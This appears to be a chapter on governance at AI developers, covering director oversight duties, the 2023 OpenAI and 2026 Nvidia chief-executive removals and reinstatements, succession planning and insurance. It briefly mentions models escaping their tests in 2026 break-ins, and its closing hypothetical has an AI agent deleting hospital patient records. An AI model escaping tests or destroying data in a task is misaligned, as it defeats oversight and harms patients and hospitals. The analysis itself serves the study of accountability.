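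Claims rarely succeed. The judge in the original case called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law". Shareholders have to show bad faith, meaning the directors knew they were not doing their job. Carelessness is not enough, so a board with a weak reporting system is usually safe. Because shareholders sue on the company's behalf, they also normally have to explain why the board can't be trusted to decide whether to sue. And they need evidence before the court gives them access to witnesses. In 2025 Delaware made this evidence harder to get by limiting most records requests to formal documents such as minutes and board papers.

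Courts have been more willing to let a case proceed when the risk was central to the business. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, had no system for monitoring food safety before contaminated products killed three people. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case go forward because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that sold little else. A court later applied the same reasoning to aircraft safety at Boeing. A director of Anthropic or OpenAI would struggle to argue that AI safety is a side issue, because each company has made it part of its stated purpose or its published commitments.

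Still, the duty mainly concerns illegal conduct. After the 2008 financial crisis, a Delaware court dismissed a similar claim against Citigroup's directors over losses on risky mortgages, because taking a bad business risk is legal. Releasing a dangerous model might not break any law either. California's fines for developers that violate their own frameworks could change this, but they also give developers' lawyers another reason to keep those frameworks vague.

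Being a public benefit corporation adds little accountability for safety decisions. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the directors' duty to weigh the public's interests. They need 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares. A fund could easily hold that many, but being harmed by a model would not give someone the right to sue under this rule. Directors without a conflict of interest also generally don't have to pay damages for weighing those interests badly. In a Caremark suit, which claims that directors failed in their duty of oversight, any money recovered goes to the company. Boeing received the $237.5 million settlement over its 737 MAX crashes, and the families of the people who died had to bring their own cases.

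OpenAI's arrangement is stronger here because a public official can enforce it. The state attorney general can take a dispute over the memorandum to a court in San Francisco. The attorney general must also get 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to give up its sole right to appoint directors, and advance notice of any material change OpenAI makes to the safety committee's authority. Anthropic has no comparable agreement with a state.

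The duty to monitor helps most by improving the information that boards receive. A sensible lawyer will tell directors to create a safety committee, keep minutes and hear from the people who run the tests, and some directors will learn things they would otherwise have missed. After the break-ins of 2026, no director of OpenAI or Anthropic can plausibly claim not to have known that models sometimes escape their tests. If their boards ignored another such warning, shareholders would have a much better case than before. But if the directors listened to the warning, discussed it for an hour and sincerely decided to carry on, they would probably not be liable, even if the decision turned out very badly.

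## Removing a leader in law and in practice

At most American companies, a majority of the board can dismiss a chief executive it thinks is making dangerous decisions, at any time and without a lawsuit or proof of misconduct. In practice, the board's power depends on how employees, investors, customers and governments react. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in 2023 and Nvidia's accepted its chief executive's resignation in 2026, and both men were back within two weeks.

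### How often boards dismiss anyone

Large American companies dismiss only about 2% of their chief executives in an average year, according to Lucian Taylor's *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?* (2010). Taylor built a model in which directors learn about a chief executive's ability from the company's profits, then weigh the gain from a better successor against the cost of a change. The model matched the real dismissal rate only if directors behaved as though each dismissal cost shareholders at least $200 million. Taylor attributed most of this to directors' own reluctance, and estimated that shareholder value would rise by 3% without it.

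Counts of dismissals leave out chief executives who resign before the board can fire them. In *Performance-Induced CEO Turnover* (2021), Jenter and Lewellen set aside the stated reasons for departures and compared how often chief executives left after bad results and after good ones. They estimated that 38% to 55% of all departures would not have happened if the company had been doing well. Boards therefore push out far more chief executives than the 2% figure suggests, though they seem to take a long time to judge a chief executive's ability.

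Like the studies of leaders' deaths, both measure financial performance and leave out safety.

### Four days at OpenAI

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, which controlled the company, had six members. Altman, his co-founder Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at the company. Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo were independent directors and held no shares in the company. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three independent directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned the same day.

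*Empire of AI*, a book by the journalist Karen Hao, describes in detail how the directors prepared to remove Altman. 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026) retells the account. The directors' only regular sources of information about the company were Altman's reports and their own contacts. According to the book, the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, told Toner that Altman made different promises to different people. Toner suggested giving him specific goals and reviewing them after 12 months. Sutskever expected that Altman would meet the goals but the problems would continue.

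Altman also disagreed with Toner about a paper she had co-written, which said that ChatGPT's launch had added to competitive pressure in the industry. According to the book, he told Sutskever that another director thought Toner should leave the board, but that director denied having said so. The independent directors then reviewed documents and screenshots that Sutskever and Murati had collected. Sutskever did not consider any single item decisive, but together the items convinced the directors that they could no longer trust Altman, who was also their main source of information about the company.

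The directors planned the vote carefully but did little to prepare for what would follow. They feared Altman would stop them if he found out, so they did not consult Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, or give Altman a chance to respond. They told Murati the evening before, and she agreed to become interim chief executive. They assumed she could keep the company running and that its reputation would attract a good successor. At a staff meeting about two hours after the announcement, someone asked whether a specific event had led to the decision, and Sutskever said he could not give details.

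Employees had no way to check the board's reasons, and they had a lot of money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to lead a purchase of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. Early on Monday, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would join it to lead a new research group.

Employees published a letter that day threatening to follow Altman and Brockman unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone at OpenAI. About 500 of some 770 employees had signed by the morning, and more than 700 eventually did. Murati was the first to sign. Sutskever also signed, three days after telling Altman he was fired. The Information reported that more than 100 OpenAI customers had contacted Anthropic over the weekend.

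The board had by then replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch. It gave in late on Tuesday, and Altman returned as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers joined. The old directors won some concessions: Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back at first, and Altman accepted an outside investigation.

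### The outside review and the lawsuit

The law firm WilmerHale carried out the investigation, interviewing dozens of people and reviewing more than 30,000 documents. Stokel-Walker recounts that it found a breakdown in trust, rather than concerns about AI safety, had led to Altman's dismissal. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the old board had acted within its authority, but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The firm also criticised the directors for acting quickly, without a full inquiry or a hearing for Altman. He rejoined the board when the review ended.

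OpenAI has not published the full report. The lawyers answered to Taylor and Summers, who had joined the board under the agreement that brought Altman back, so the review was independent of Altman but not of that agreement.

Toner gave the old board's side in a May 2024 podcast. She said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes on several occasions. Taylor replied that the review had not found product safety to be the reason for the dismissal, and that over 95% of employees had asked for Altman's return. Altman later called the episode "a big failure of governance by well-meaning people, myself included". The accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because directors can distrust what they are told about safety even if no particular model has alarmed them.

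More details emerged in a lawsuit by Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and accused it of abandoning its charitable purpose. Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. Most of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati, and he had not checked some of the claims with the people involved. He called the process rushed and the board inexperienced. He also testified that directors had talked to Anthropic that weekend about a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI, and that he had opposed the merger.

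This testimony makes the decision look less sudden but less well supported, because much of the evidence was second-hand. Sutskever also said he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. The lawsuit was about OpenAI's change from a charity into a business, so it could not settle whether the directors were right about Altman.

### Why a removal can come undone

A leader's dismissal lasts only if enough employees, investors and customers stay with the company. Each has to guess what the others will do, so an employee who would happily work for a new chief executive may still leave if everyone else seems to be leaving.

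Suppose, with invented numbers, that a board has just dismissed a founder. An employee who stays will have shares worth $2 million if most colleagues stay too, but only $200,000 if most of them leave. The employee could also take another job worth $800,000. If p is the probability that most colleagues stay, staying is the better choice when, in millions of dollars:

2p + 0.2(1 − p) > 0.8

This is true when p is more than about 33%, so even a rather pessimistic employee stays. Then a large competitor offers everyone a package worth $1.8 million. The 0.8 becomes 1.8, and p must be more than about 89%. Leaving is now much safer, so a small doubt about colleagues is enough to make the employee leave, even if their loyalty to the founder hasn't changed, and a public letter with hundreds of signatures creates that doubt.

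The board has its own calculation. Say the directors value the company, counting its mission as well as its money, at 90 points if the staff stay under a new leader and 10 points if most of them leave. Taking the founder back is worth 70 points, because the directors expect the founder to do some harm. If q is the probability that the staff stay, holding out is better when:

90q + 10(1 − q) > 70

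So q must be more than 75%. Directors who are 90% sure of the staff expect 82 points from the dismissal and go ahead. If a letter then cuts their confidence to 20%, they expect only 26 points and should take the founder back, even if their opinion of the founder hasn't changed.

Signing a letter is also much easier than resigning. Some of OpenAI's employees may have signed with no intention of moving to Microsoft, because bringing Altman back was the best way to save their share sale. The directors could only find out how many were bluffing by risking the company.

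A nonprofit board might accept that risk if it thought the founder was dangerous enough. In their letter, employees said OpenAI's directors had told managers that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". But if most of the staff had moved to Microsoft, they could have continued the same research outside the nonprofit's control, and the directors would have lost the company without making the technology much safer.

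### Eleven days at Nvidia

Nvidia supplies most of the chips that developers use to train AI models, but it is not a frontier developer. Jensen Huang co-founded the company and ran it for 33 years. He owns only about 3.5% of the shares and has no special voting rights, so he has much less formal power than Zuckerberg.

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive and as a director on 12 November 2026, after reports about his personal conduct. US officials suspected that someone he had had a relationship with was spying for China, which China denied. Almazora (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns as shares tumble on succession fears*, reported that Nvidia denied wrongdoing and that its board said it had no reason to believe anyone had compromised company secrets. The finance chief, Colette Kress, became interim chief executive, and Harvey Jones became the board's first chair.

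On 17 November Jones told investors that Huang had left voluntarily and that the board "does not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO". Huang said the same day that he would be honoured to return if the board thought it best. Almazora (2026), in *Back by popular demand*, described the campaign that followed. An open letter drew more than 206,000 signatures, over 10,000 of them from people who said they worked at Nvidia. Two investment firms that owned shares asked the board to leave open the possibility of Huang's return. On Sunday 22 November, President Trump said he hoped Nvidia would rehire Huang.

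The next day, the board voted unanimously to reinstate Huang. NVIDIA said the directors had met several times with Huang and were satisfied with his candour and ability to lead, and that senior government officials had given them confidence that his return posed no national security risk. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports that Trump cited an assurance from the attorney general that officials knew of no evidence that Huang had broken the law.

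Trump claimed to have persuaded the board himself. The directors' own investigation was still going on when they reinstated the chief executive, though they may well have learned something reassuring in those six days. Jones remained chair. The company had also set up a board committee on national security and export controls, and it began looking for a chief compliance officer. OpenAI had also reinstated its chief executive before the outside investigation was finished, so in both cases the investigators had to judge someone the board had just found it couldn't do without.

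### Nvidia's share price, day by day

Huang's departure was only one of the things that moved Nvidia's shares. On 9 November, the day after he apologised to staff, the shares lost 4.27% while the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose 2.3%, according to 中国宁波网's *英伟达收跌4.27%创7个月新低 市值一日蒸发超1900亿美元* (2026). On the day he resigned, they fell by as much as 14% at the open but recovered most of that by the close. The rival chipmakers AMD and Broadcom each rose by more than 5%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as Nvidia CEO exit rattles AI trade* (2026). Investors evidently expected them to benefit.

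That changed over the following week. HSBC downgraded Nvidia on 13 November, and Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed as chip sell-off deepens* (2026) quoted an investor who expected Nvidia's financing of its customers to end. On 16 November Nvidia's shares fell 4.12%, but those of Intel, Micron, Marvell and Arm each fell more than 6%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks tank as AI sell-off deepens ahead of Nvidia earnings* (2026).

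Nvidia fell another 0.44% on 17 November (Xinhua's *U.S. stocks fall for 4th straight day as AI sell-off deepens* (2026)). After the close it announced that quarterly revenue had doubled, and the shares gained 2.3% in after-hours trading (Phillips's *Nvidia's First Report Without Jensen Huang* (2026)). Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as Nvidia's post-earnings rally fizzles* (2026) reported that the shares lost that gain the next day and that minutes from the US central bank had strengthened expectations of higher interest rates. Nvidia fell 2.9% that day (Choe's *S&P 500 losing streak hits five days* (2026)).

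The worst day was 20 November, after reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission was examining Nvidia's accounting. AMD, Micron and Broadcom also fell by more than 10% (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens*, 2026). When Huang returned on 23 November, Nvidia's shares were up 29% just before the market opened and about 34% at midday (Nolan, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*, 2026). They closed up 31.48% and fell 5.86% the next day (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks close mixed as tech shares retreat from rebound*, 2026).

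| November 2026 | Outside trading hours or during the day | At the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | | $179, down 4.3% |
| 11 | | $174, down 2.8% over two days |
| 12 (resignation) | Down 11.9% before the open, then as much as 14% at the open | $166, down 4.3% |
| 13 | | $163, down 2.0% |
| 16 | | $156, down 4.1% |
| 17 | Up 2.3% after hours | $155, down 0.4% |
| 18 | Rose early, then fell | $151, down 2.9% |
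| 19 | | $146, down 3.3% |
| 20 | | $126, down 14.0% |
| 23 (reinstatement) | Up 29% before the open, about 34% at midday | $165, up 31.5% |
| 24 | | $155, down 5.9% |

Some of these closing prices are worked out from the percentage changes, and all are rounded.

The simple event-study method gives very different values for Huang on the two main days. The S&P 500 fell by 0.35% on 12 November and rose by about 4.7% on 23 November, so Nvidia's abnormal returns were:

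Resignation: −4.3% − (−0.35%) = about −4%

Reinstatement: 31.5% − 4.7% = about 27%

The two figures differ too much for both to measure only what investors thought Huang was worth to the company. The first is probably too small, because investors had been expecting him to go and had already sold. The second probably includes relief that the president was openly supporting Nvidia, which needs government permission to sell its best chips to China. By the close on 24 November, with Huang back in charge, the shares were at the same price as a week earlier, when he was gone. They were still about 11% lower than on the day before he resigned, while the S&P 500 had lost about 5.5%.

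Nvidia's business held up well without Huang. Its forecast for the next quarter beat analysts' expectations, and customers were still waiting for chips. BNN Bloomberg's *‘Business as usual’* (2026) reported that Kress promised on her first earnings call to be "disciplined in how we commit capital". That promise may have worried companies that relied on Nvidia's money. 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Surges 31% as Jensen Huang Returns as CEO on November 23* (2026) reported that shares in CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, rose by more than 22% on the day Huang returned.

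Nvidia's board was in a stronger position than OpenAI's had been. Nvidia's employees had signed a letter of support but showed no sign of leaving en masse, and no competitor was offering to hire them all. The directors could probably have kept Huang out if they had been willing to face angry shareholders and an angry president for a few more months.

### Founders who left despite their votes

By contrast, the founders of Uber and WeWork left despite having strong voting rights. In June 2017 five investors with about 40% of Uber's votes demanded that its co-founder and chief executive, Travis Kalanick, resign. An outside investigation had just criticised the company's culture, and several senior managers had left. Kalanick and his allies reportedly had enough votes to resist, but he resigned within hours. Uber was losing billions of dollars a year and needed its investors' help to raise more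 money and eventually sell shares to the public.

Kalanick still had some formal power. He stayed on the board, and that September he used his right to appoint directors to add two without consulting the rest of the board. His extra votes ended only in January 2018, as part of a large investment by the Japanese company SoftBank.

WeWork, which rented out office space, was in more urgent trouble. It was running out of cash, and a $6 billion loan depended on its plan to sell shares to the public in 2019. Investors had valued the company at $47 billion that January, but in the summer they balked at its losses and at the power of its co-founder Adam Neumann, who controlled a majority of the votes and could have replaced the whole board. Neumann resigned in September under pressure from SoftBank, his largest outside backer. SoftBank's rescue deal in October would have let him sell nearly $1 billion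 of shares and paid him a $185 million consulting fee, although the two sides later fought over the terms.

| Case | Could others remove the leader on paper? | Who put on the pressure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Yes | Staff and Microsoft, for the leader | Returned after four days |
| Nvidia, 2026 | Yes | Shareholders, technology leaders and the president, for the leader | Returned after 11 days |
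| Uber, 2017 | Only with difficulty | Large investors, against the leader | Left for good |
| WeWork, 2019 | No | The largest investor, against the leader | Left for good |

The outcome depended on what the company most needed. OpenAI needed its staff, who could take their knowledge to Microsoft within a week, while WeWork needed cash, and the people who had it wanted Neumann gone. The companies' prospects mattered too. People at OpenAI and Nvidia were getting rich under the existing leader and had a lot to lose from a change, whereas investors in Uber and WeWork thought a change might save their money.

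These cases are unusually dramatic, and they are weak evidence of how often removals fail. Most chief executives whom boards dismiss don't come back, and hardly anyone writes about them. But the leaders of frontier developers resemble Altman and Huang more than they resemble a typical chief executive, because they are well-known founders of very fast-growing companies.

OpenAI's directors could have improved their chances by completing an inquiry first, so that they had evidence to show the staff. They could also have waited until the share sale was over and found a successor whom senior managers had agreed to support. Each step would have meant telling more people, which would have raised the risk that Altman would find out and stop them. A board that had its own lawyers and met regularly without the chief executive could more easily keep such preparations quiet.

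### Who could remove today's leaders

| Leader | Who could remove them on paper | Main obstacle in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, OpenAI | The company's board, which the OpenAI Foundation appoints | Staff and investors, and directors who sit on both boards |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | The board, most of whose seats the trust fills | The other founders and the staff |
| Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind | Pichai | None that is obvious |
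| Pichai, Google and Alphabet | Alphabet's board | Page and Brin, if they support him |
| Zuckerberg, Meta | Meta's board | He can replace the directors |
| Musk, SpaceXAI | SpaceX's board | He can replace the directors |
| Liang, DeepSeek | Nobody without his agreement, as far as outsiders can tell | His ownership of the company |

Google is the only one of the six developers where removing the person in charge of AI would probably be routine. It changed the head of its AI unit in August 2026 without a staff revolt, though Hassabis moved to another senior post rather than being dismissed.

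OpenAI's board has the same formal power over Altman as in 2023, but it is unclear whether it could use that power more successfully now. California's attorney general now has an agreement with the company and could publicly back a board that acted on safety grounds. But directors remember that the 2023 attempt failed, and they are less likely to try to remove him if they expect to fail again.

Anthropic's directors have never tested their power over Amodei. The trust can protect the directors it elects from the founders' votes, which is more protection than Meta's directors have. But several of the founders are senior researchers or executives, and if they all threatened to leave with Amodei, the board would face much the same choice as OpenAI's did. Rivals would be eager to hire them. To remove him, the trust's directors would need support from at least some of the founders, or evidence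 strong enough to persuade the staff without the founders' help.

Removing Zuckerberg or Musk would take the kind of investor pressure that forced out Kalanick and Neumann. Meta's advertising business earns large profits, so the company has little need for money that investors could withhold. OpenAI and Anthropic depend far more on outside funding, which gives their investors more influence, although Anthropic has just raised enough to last for some time. Investors who forced out a founder would most likely do it to protect their money, and might prefer a successor who released models faster.

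Governments also have power over leaders, regardless of a company's rules. Trump helped Huang get his job back, and the same influence could help push someone out. In 2020, Chinese regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group from selling shares to the public, days after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them. He later gave up control of the company. Liang's shares would probably not protect him if the Chinese government wanted someone else to run DeepSeek.

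## Succession when a leader leaves or cannot act

A succession plan sets out who takes over, and with what authority, if a leader leaves suddenly or on schedule. In 2023, OpenAI's board appointed two interim chief executives in three days. When Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia in November 2026, the company's finance chief became interim chief executive.

An emergency succession follows a death, accident or sudden illness, and someone must take charge within hours, often without speaking to the predecessor. In a planned succession, the board chooses the date and the successor, and the outgoing leader helps. A succession is contested when people disagree about whether the leader has actually left or who should take over. A deputy who could step in during an emergency may be useless in a contested succession. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is the obvious stand-in if Altman falls ill, but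 he resigned within hours of Altman's dismissal in 2023 and might well do the same if Altman were dismissed again.

An AI developer's succession plan has to settle who inherits the authority to release or halt a model, in addition to the usual questions of who signs contracts and who talks to investors. OpenAI's framework lets Altman designate someone to make release decisions, though it is unclear whether that person would keep the authority if Altman died. At Anthropic, Amodei shares the decision with the Responsible Scaling Officer, and an acting chief executive would presumably inherit his role in it. If the board made that officer acting chief executive, one person would hold both roles in the decision.

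A successor has no legal duty to honour promises the old leader made personally in an essay or a post, such as Amodei's and Altman's offers of permanent access to outside evaluators. OpenAI's memorandum with California's attorney general does bind the company, whoever runs it. Hassabis had already handed over daily control of Gemini when he supported a slowdown in September, so his support did not commit Kavukcuoglu or Pichai to anything.

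### How many companies have a plan

Most American companies have changed leaders without a published plan. In *CEO Succession Roulette*, Cvijanović, Gantchev and Li (2022) studied more than 3,000 public companies that changed chief executives between 1994 and 2010 and found that only 12.9% of the changes followed a succession plan. They counted a plan only if the company had disclosed it at least a year earlier and referred to it when describing the change. They also cite a 2014 survey in which directors judged 17% of companies effective at succession planning. According to Alpha Apex Group's *CEO Succession Planning*, the recruitment firm Heidrick & Struggles more recently found that 26% of respondents called chief executive succession a top priority and treated it as one.

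Companies with a succession plan were 6.6% less likely to force out their chief executive and 7.1% less likely to appoint an interim one. They were also less likely to lose other senior managers afterwards. Their share prices swung less during the new leader's first year, and the new leaders tended to stay longer, which Cvijanović and colleagues take as a sign that boards had chosen better.

Succession planning also seems to make boards more willing to dismiss a chief executive. At companies with a plan, the chief executive's job depended more closely on results, presumably because directors fear a dismissal less when they know who would take over. The same should apply when a chief executive makes a dangerous decision about a model, since a board with no successor ready has a reason to overlook it.

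Some of these differences may come from the boards rather than the plans. Entrenched chief executives and less independent boards are more likely to resist formal planning, so the companies with plans may have been better run already. Cvijanović and colleagues matched companies on observable characteristics, which makes this explanation less likely but cannot rule it out. The resistance to planning among entrenched chief executives and less independent boards also suggests that founder-controlled AI developers are among the companies least likely to have a serious plan.

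*A Model of CEO Succession Planning as a Risky Investment* argues that succession planning takes up directors' time, can set the board against the chief executive and may still produce a bad result. These are reasonable objections to grooming a successor for years, but they apply much less to a short emergency plan.

Since 2003, the New York Stock Exchange has required its listed companies to address succession, including in an emergency, in their governance guidelines, but it does not specify how much detail they must publish. The rule does not cover Anthropic, Alphabet or Meta because they chose to list on Nasdaq.

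### Apple and Steve Jobs's illness

Apple prepared well for losing its co-founder and chief executive, Steve Jobs, but told the public very little. Jobs learned in October 2003 that he had a rare form of pancreatic cancer. Some directors reportedly knew, but Apple announced nothing until after his surgery the following summer. In January 2009, after months of speculation about his weight, Jobs said he had a hormone imbalance with a simple remedy and would stay in charge. Nine days later he said the problem was more complex than he had thought, and took leave until the end of June. In June the *Wall Street Journal* revealed that he had received a liver transplant that spring.

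Tim Cook, who ran Apple's operations, took over daily management each time Jobs was away, while Jobs kept a say in major decisions. Cook had done this three times by 2011, so Apple had tested him more thoroughly than most companies can test a successor.

Apple still refused to publish its plan, arguing that disclosure would help competitors recruit its executives, and by the strict definition in the succession study it would have counted as a company without a plan. In February 2011, with Jobs on leave again, shareholders voted down a union pension fund's proposal that Apple publish the plan. When Jobs resigned that August, six weeks before his death, he asked the board to carry out the plan and appoint Cook. The shares fell by less than 1% the next day.

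Investors had a fair complaint about the nine days in January 2009, because they traded shares relying on a reassuring statement that turned out to be wrong. But American securities law has no specific rule requiring a company to disclose its chief executive's illness, and a sick person has some claim to privacy. People outside the company don't need the diagnosis, so an AI developer could keep it private and still announce, on the first day of an absence, who is acting as leader and what that person can decide.

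### What the developers have disclosed

Companies that sell shares to the public must warn investors about serious risks, and these warnings routinely cover the loss of a leader. SpaceX's prospectus calls Musk, the company's chief executive and chief technology officer, the "driving force behind our growth, innovation, and operational success", according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026). The prospectus warns that his death, disability or unwillingness to continue could significantly disrupt the company's management. It also warns about the attention he gives to Tesla and his other companies.

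If Musk died or became incapacitated, his voting control of SpaceX would presumably pass to his heirs or to whoever manages the trusts that hold his high-vote shares. *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX's Governance* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) points out that the prospectus does not disclose who these people are. Someone unknown to the public could therefore choose the directors of a frontier developer.

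Meta's annual reports have said that Zuckerberg's shares will go to people or entities he has designated. They also warn that he and other managers take part in combat sports, extreme sports and recreational aviation, which could injure or kill them. Alphabet's reports have described Pichai as critical to the company. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's prospectus lists Amodei's reputation among its risks. This differs from the risk of losing a leader, because a leader with a damaged reputation can hurt a company by staying.

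None of the six developers appears to have publicly named a successor to its chief executive. OpenAI and Anthropic each have a president who could step in, and both presidents are founders with close ties to the person they would replace. Anthropic's founders can name who would take over their votes, but that does not decide who would run the company.

### What key-person insurance pays for

Key-person insurance pays a company an agreed sum if an executive dies or, under some policies, becomes unable to work. The company pays the premiums and can spend the payout on finding a replacement, repaying worried lenders or making up for lost profit. SpaceX told investors, "We do not maintain key-person life insurance on Mr. Musk." 24/7 Wall St. said in *The Question About Elon Musk That SpaceX Refuses to Answer* (2026) that this should make investors pause. Alphabet has said that it has no key-person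 policies either.

Large companies have some reason to go without key-person insurance. National Law Review's *If You're Buying SpaceX, Can You Insure the Elon Musk Risk?* (2026) attributed $1 trillion or more of SpaceX's expected value to Musk and concluded that no single insurer could cover even $40 billion of it. No one sells a policy large enough to cover much of such a loss, and a company with billions in cash can pay to recruit a replacement itself.

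Key-person insurance would not help outsiders. The buyer of a life insurance policy generally has to stand to lose from the death, because otherwise the policy would be a bet on it. The payment covers only the buyer's loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has insured its chief executive's life for $200 million. The chief executive dies, nobody is sure who is in charge, and a faulty model runs for two more days and does $3 billion of damage to hospitals and banks. The insurer pays the developer $200 million. The hospitals and banks have no claim on the policy and would have to sue. If the chief executive had been alive and reckless, the policy would have paid nothing.

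Liability insurance covers harm to other people, up to a limit. Nolan reported Anthropic's warning that a catastrophic AI incident would exceed what any single insurer, and possibly the whole insurance industry, could cover.

### Handovers in 2025 and 2026

Safe Superintelligence, a small AI laboratory, lost its chief executive in June 2025, when Daniel Gross left for Meta, which had reportedly tried to buy the company first. Ilya Sutskever, who had founded the company with Gross and Daniel Levy after leaving OpenAI, became chief executive, and Levy became president. The change caused little visible trouble, but it was easier than it might have been because the technical staff already reported to Sutskever and the company had no product in use that someone might need the authority to halt.

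Fidji Simo, OpenAI's second most senior executive, ran the business and its products, which left Altman free to concentrate on research, computing power and safety. Stanciuc's *Fidji Simo steps down from OpenAI's number two job* (2026) reported that she went on medical leave and moved to a part-time advisory role in July 2026. 中财网's *OpenAI二号高管因病离职 Altman急寻IPO接班人* (2026), drawing on the *Wall Street Journal*, described the remaining team as thin and suggested that the chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, might take on more. By late August, Dresser and Brad Lightcap, the former chief operating officer, were also out. Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter post about the changes, said Brockman was running the company from day to day.

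OpenAI handled the loss of its data centre chief better. It had divided his job among three executives before he left, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI data center chief leaves the company as exec exodus continues*. But overall, more of the company now depends on Altman and Brockman, who could well leave together.

At least six of Musk's 11 co-founders at xAI had left by February 2026. Musk kept formal authority, but he lost people who could have told him he was wrong about a technical question. SpaceX admitted in *S-1/A#2*, an amended prospectus, that it was having trouble recruiting engineers, particularly for AI, and that continued turnover could cause problems as its AI business grew.

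Google DeepMind's change in August 2026 looks the most like a planned succession. Kavukcuoglu already knew the technology and the staff, Hassabis stayed on as chairman, and Pichai remained above both. A founder-run company has nobody above its leader who could provide the same continuity. At Anthropic, founders' departures would also shift control, because the founders' special share expires once too few of them remain. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company after that.

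### When safety staff leave

Losing a senior safety researcher can matter as much as losing a chief executive. The researcher may be one of the few people who can tell whether a strange test result is serious, and may have been the one willing to say so.

A promise can also lapse when the people it was made to leave. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a new team working on the control of very advanced AI, but the team reportedly never received anything close to that share. The team's leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days. Leike said publicly that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products".

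OpenAI's head of preparedness, who led work on its safety framework, moved to a different job at the company in April 2025. OpenAI publicly advertised for a new head that December and hired one from Anthropic early the next year. The Safety Advisory Group continued its work in the meantime, so the gap was only partial, but a company would probably not leave its finance chief's post open for that long. Anthropic did better in October 2024, when one co-founder took over directly from another as Responsible Scaling Officer and the company announced the new officer by name.

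Anthropic has also lost safety staff. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team, resigned in February 2026 with a public letter about how hard it was to let values govern actions. Jacob Coxon resigned before Amodei called for a slowdown. The State of AI reports that Coxon told the *Wall Street Journal* that in the most aggressive scenarios things could be out of control by the end of 2027. Such resignations inform the public, but they also remove a likely objector from later debates inside the company. Staff can also be heard without leaving. Evan Hubinger was still employed at Anthropic when he gave his own estimate of the danger from future systems in September 2026.

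It is hard to say how much these departures changed. No developer is publicly known to have released a model that a departed researcher would have stopped, but outsiders would probably not find out if one had.

### Seventy-two hours without the chief executive

Suppose a chief executive goes sailing on a Friday afternoon and cannot be reached until Monday. At 6 that evening, several hospitals report that an AI agent they use to maintain their software is deleting patient records.

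The engineer on duty could cut off the service in minutes but believes that only the chief executive may order it. The chief executive doesn't answer the phone, so the engineer calls the president, who is not sure she has the power either and asks a lawyer. By midnight the agent has deleted records at 20 more hospitals.

On Saturday morning the president is ready to shut the model down. The head of sales objects that other hospitals use it to schedule operations, and that cutting them off could hurt patients too. A narrower step, such as removing the agent's permission to delete files, might be best, but someone still has to decide. At OpenAI, Altman's delegate could decide if Altman had picked one and the delegation covered models already in use. The nonprofit's safety committee can halt a release, but whether it can withdraw a model already on sale may depend on that unpublished contract.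 At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer would be available, but would probably have to work out with the board who was acting for Amodei. DeepSeek could only warn the hospitals, because it could not recall weights they had already downloaded.

Legal deadlines still apply when the chief executive is unavailable. California gives large developers 24 hours to report certain incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, so a deadline could fall on a Saturday evening.

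On Sunday a message arrives from the chief executive's account telling staff to switch the agent back on. It may be genuine, or someone may have stolen the phone. A voice call would not prove who sent it, since AI can imitate voices. By Monday the engineers have a fix and want to restart the service. Stopping the agent was urgent, but restarting it can wait, so a second person should check the fix first. The chief executive then comes ashore and disagrees with everything the president did.

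A plan that would help on such a weekend must already say:

- who acts for the chief executive, with at least two people in reserve, and who would do it if the leader's departure were contested;
- how long the leader must be out of contact before the stand-in takes over, and who declares it;
- which decisions the stand-in can make, with any one of several people able to halt or restrict a model but two needed to release or restart one;
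- who has the access and skill to carry out a shutdown at any hour, and when they last practised;
- how staff check that an instruction really comes from the leader;
- who informs the directors, the trust or safety committee, regulators and customers, and by when;
- who fills a vacant safety post, and whether the acting chief executive may hold it as well;
- which of the previous leader's promises still bind the company, and who can change them;
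- when the stand-in's authority ends, and whether a returning leader can reverse a shutdown alone.

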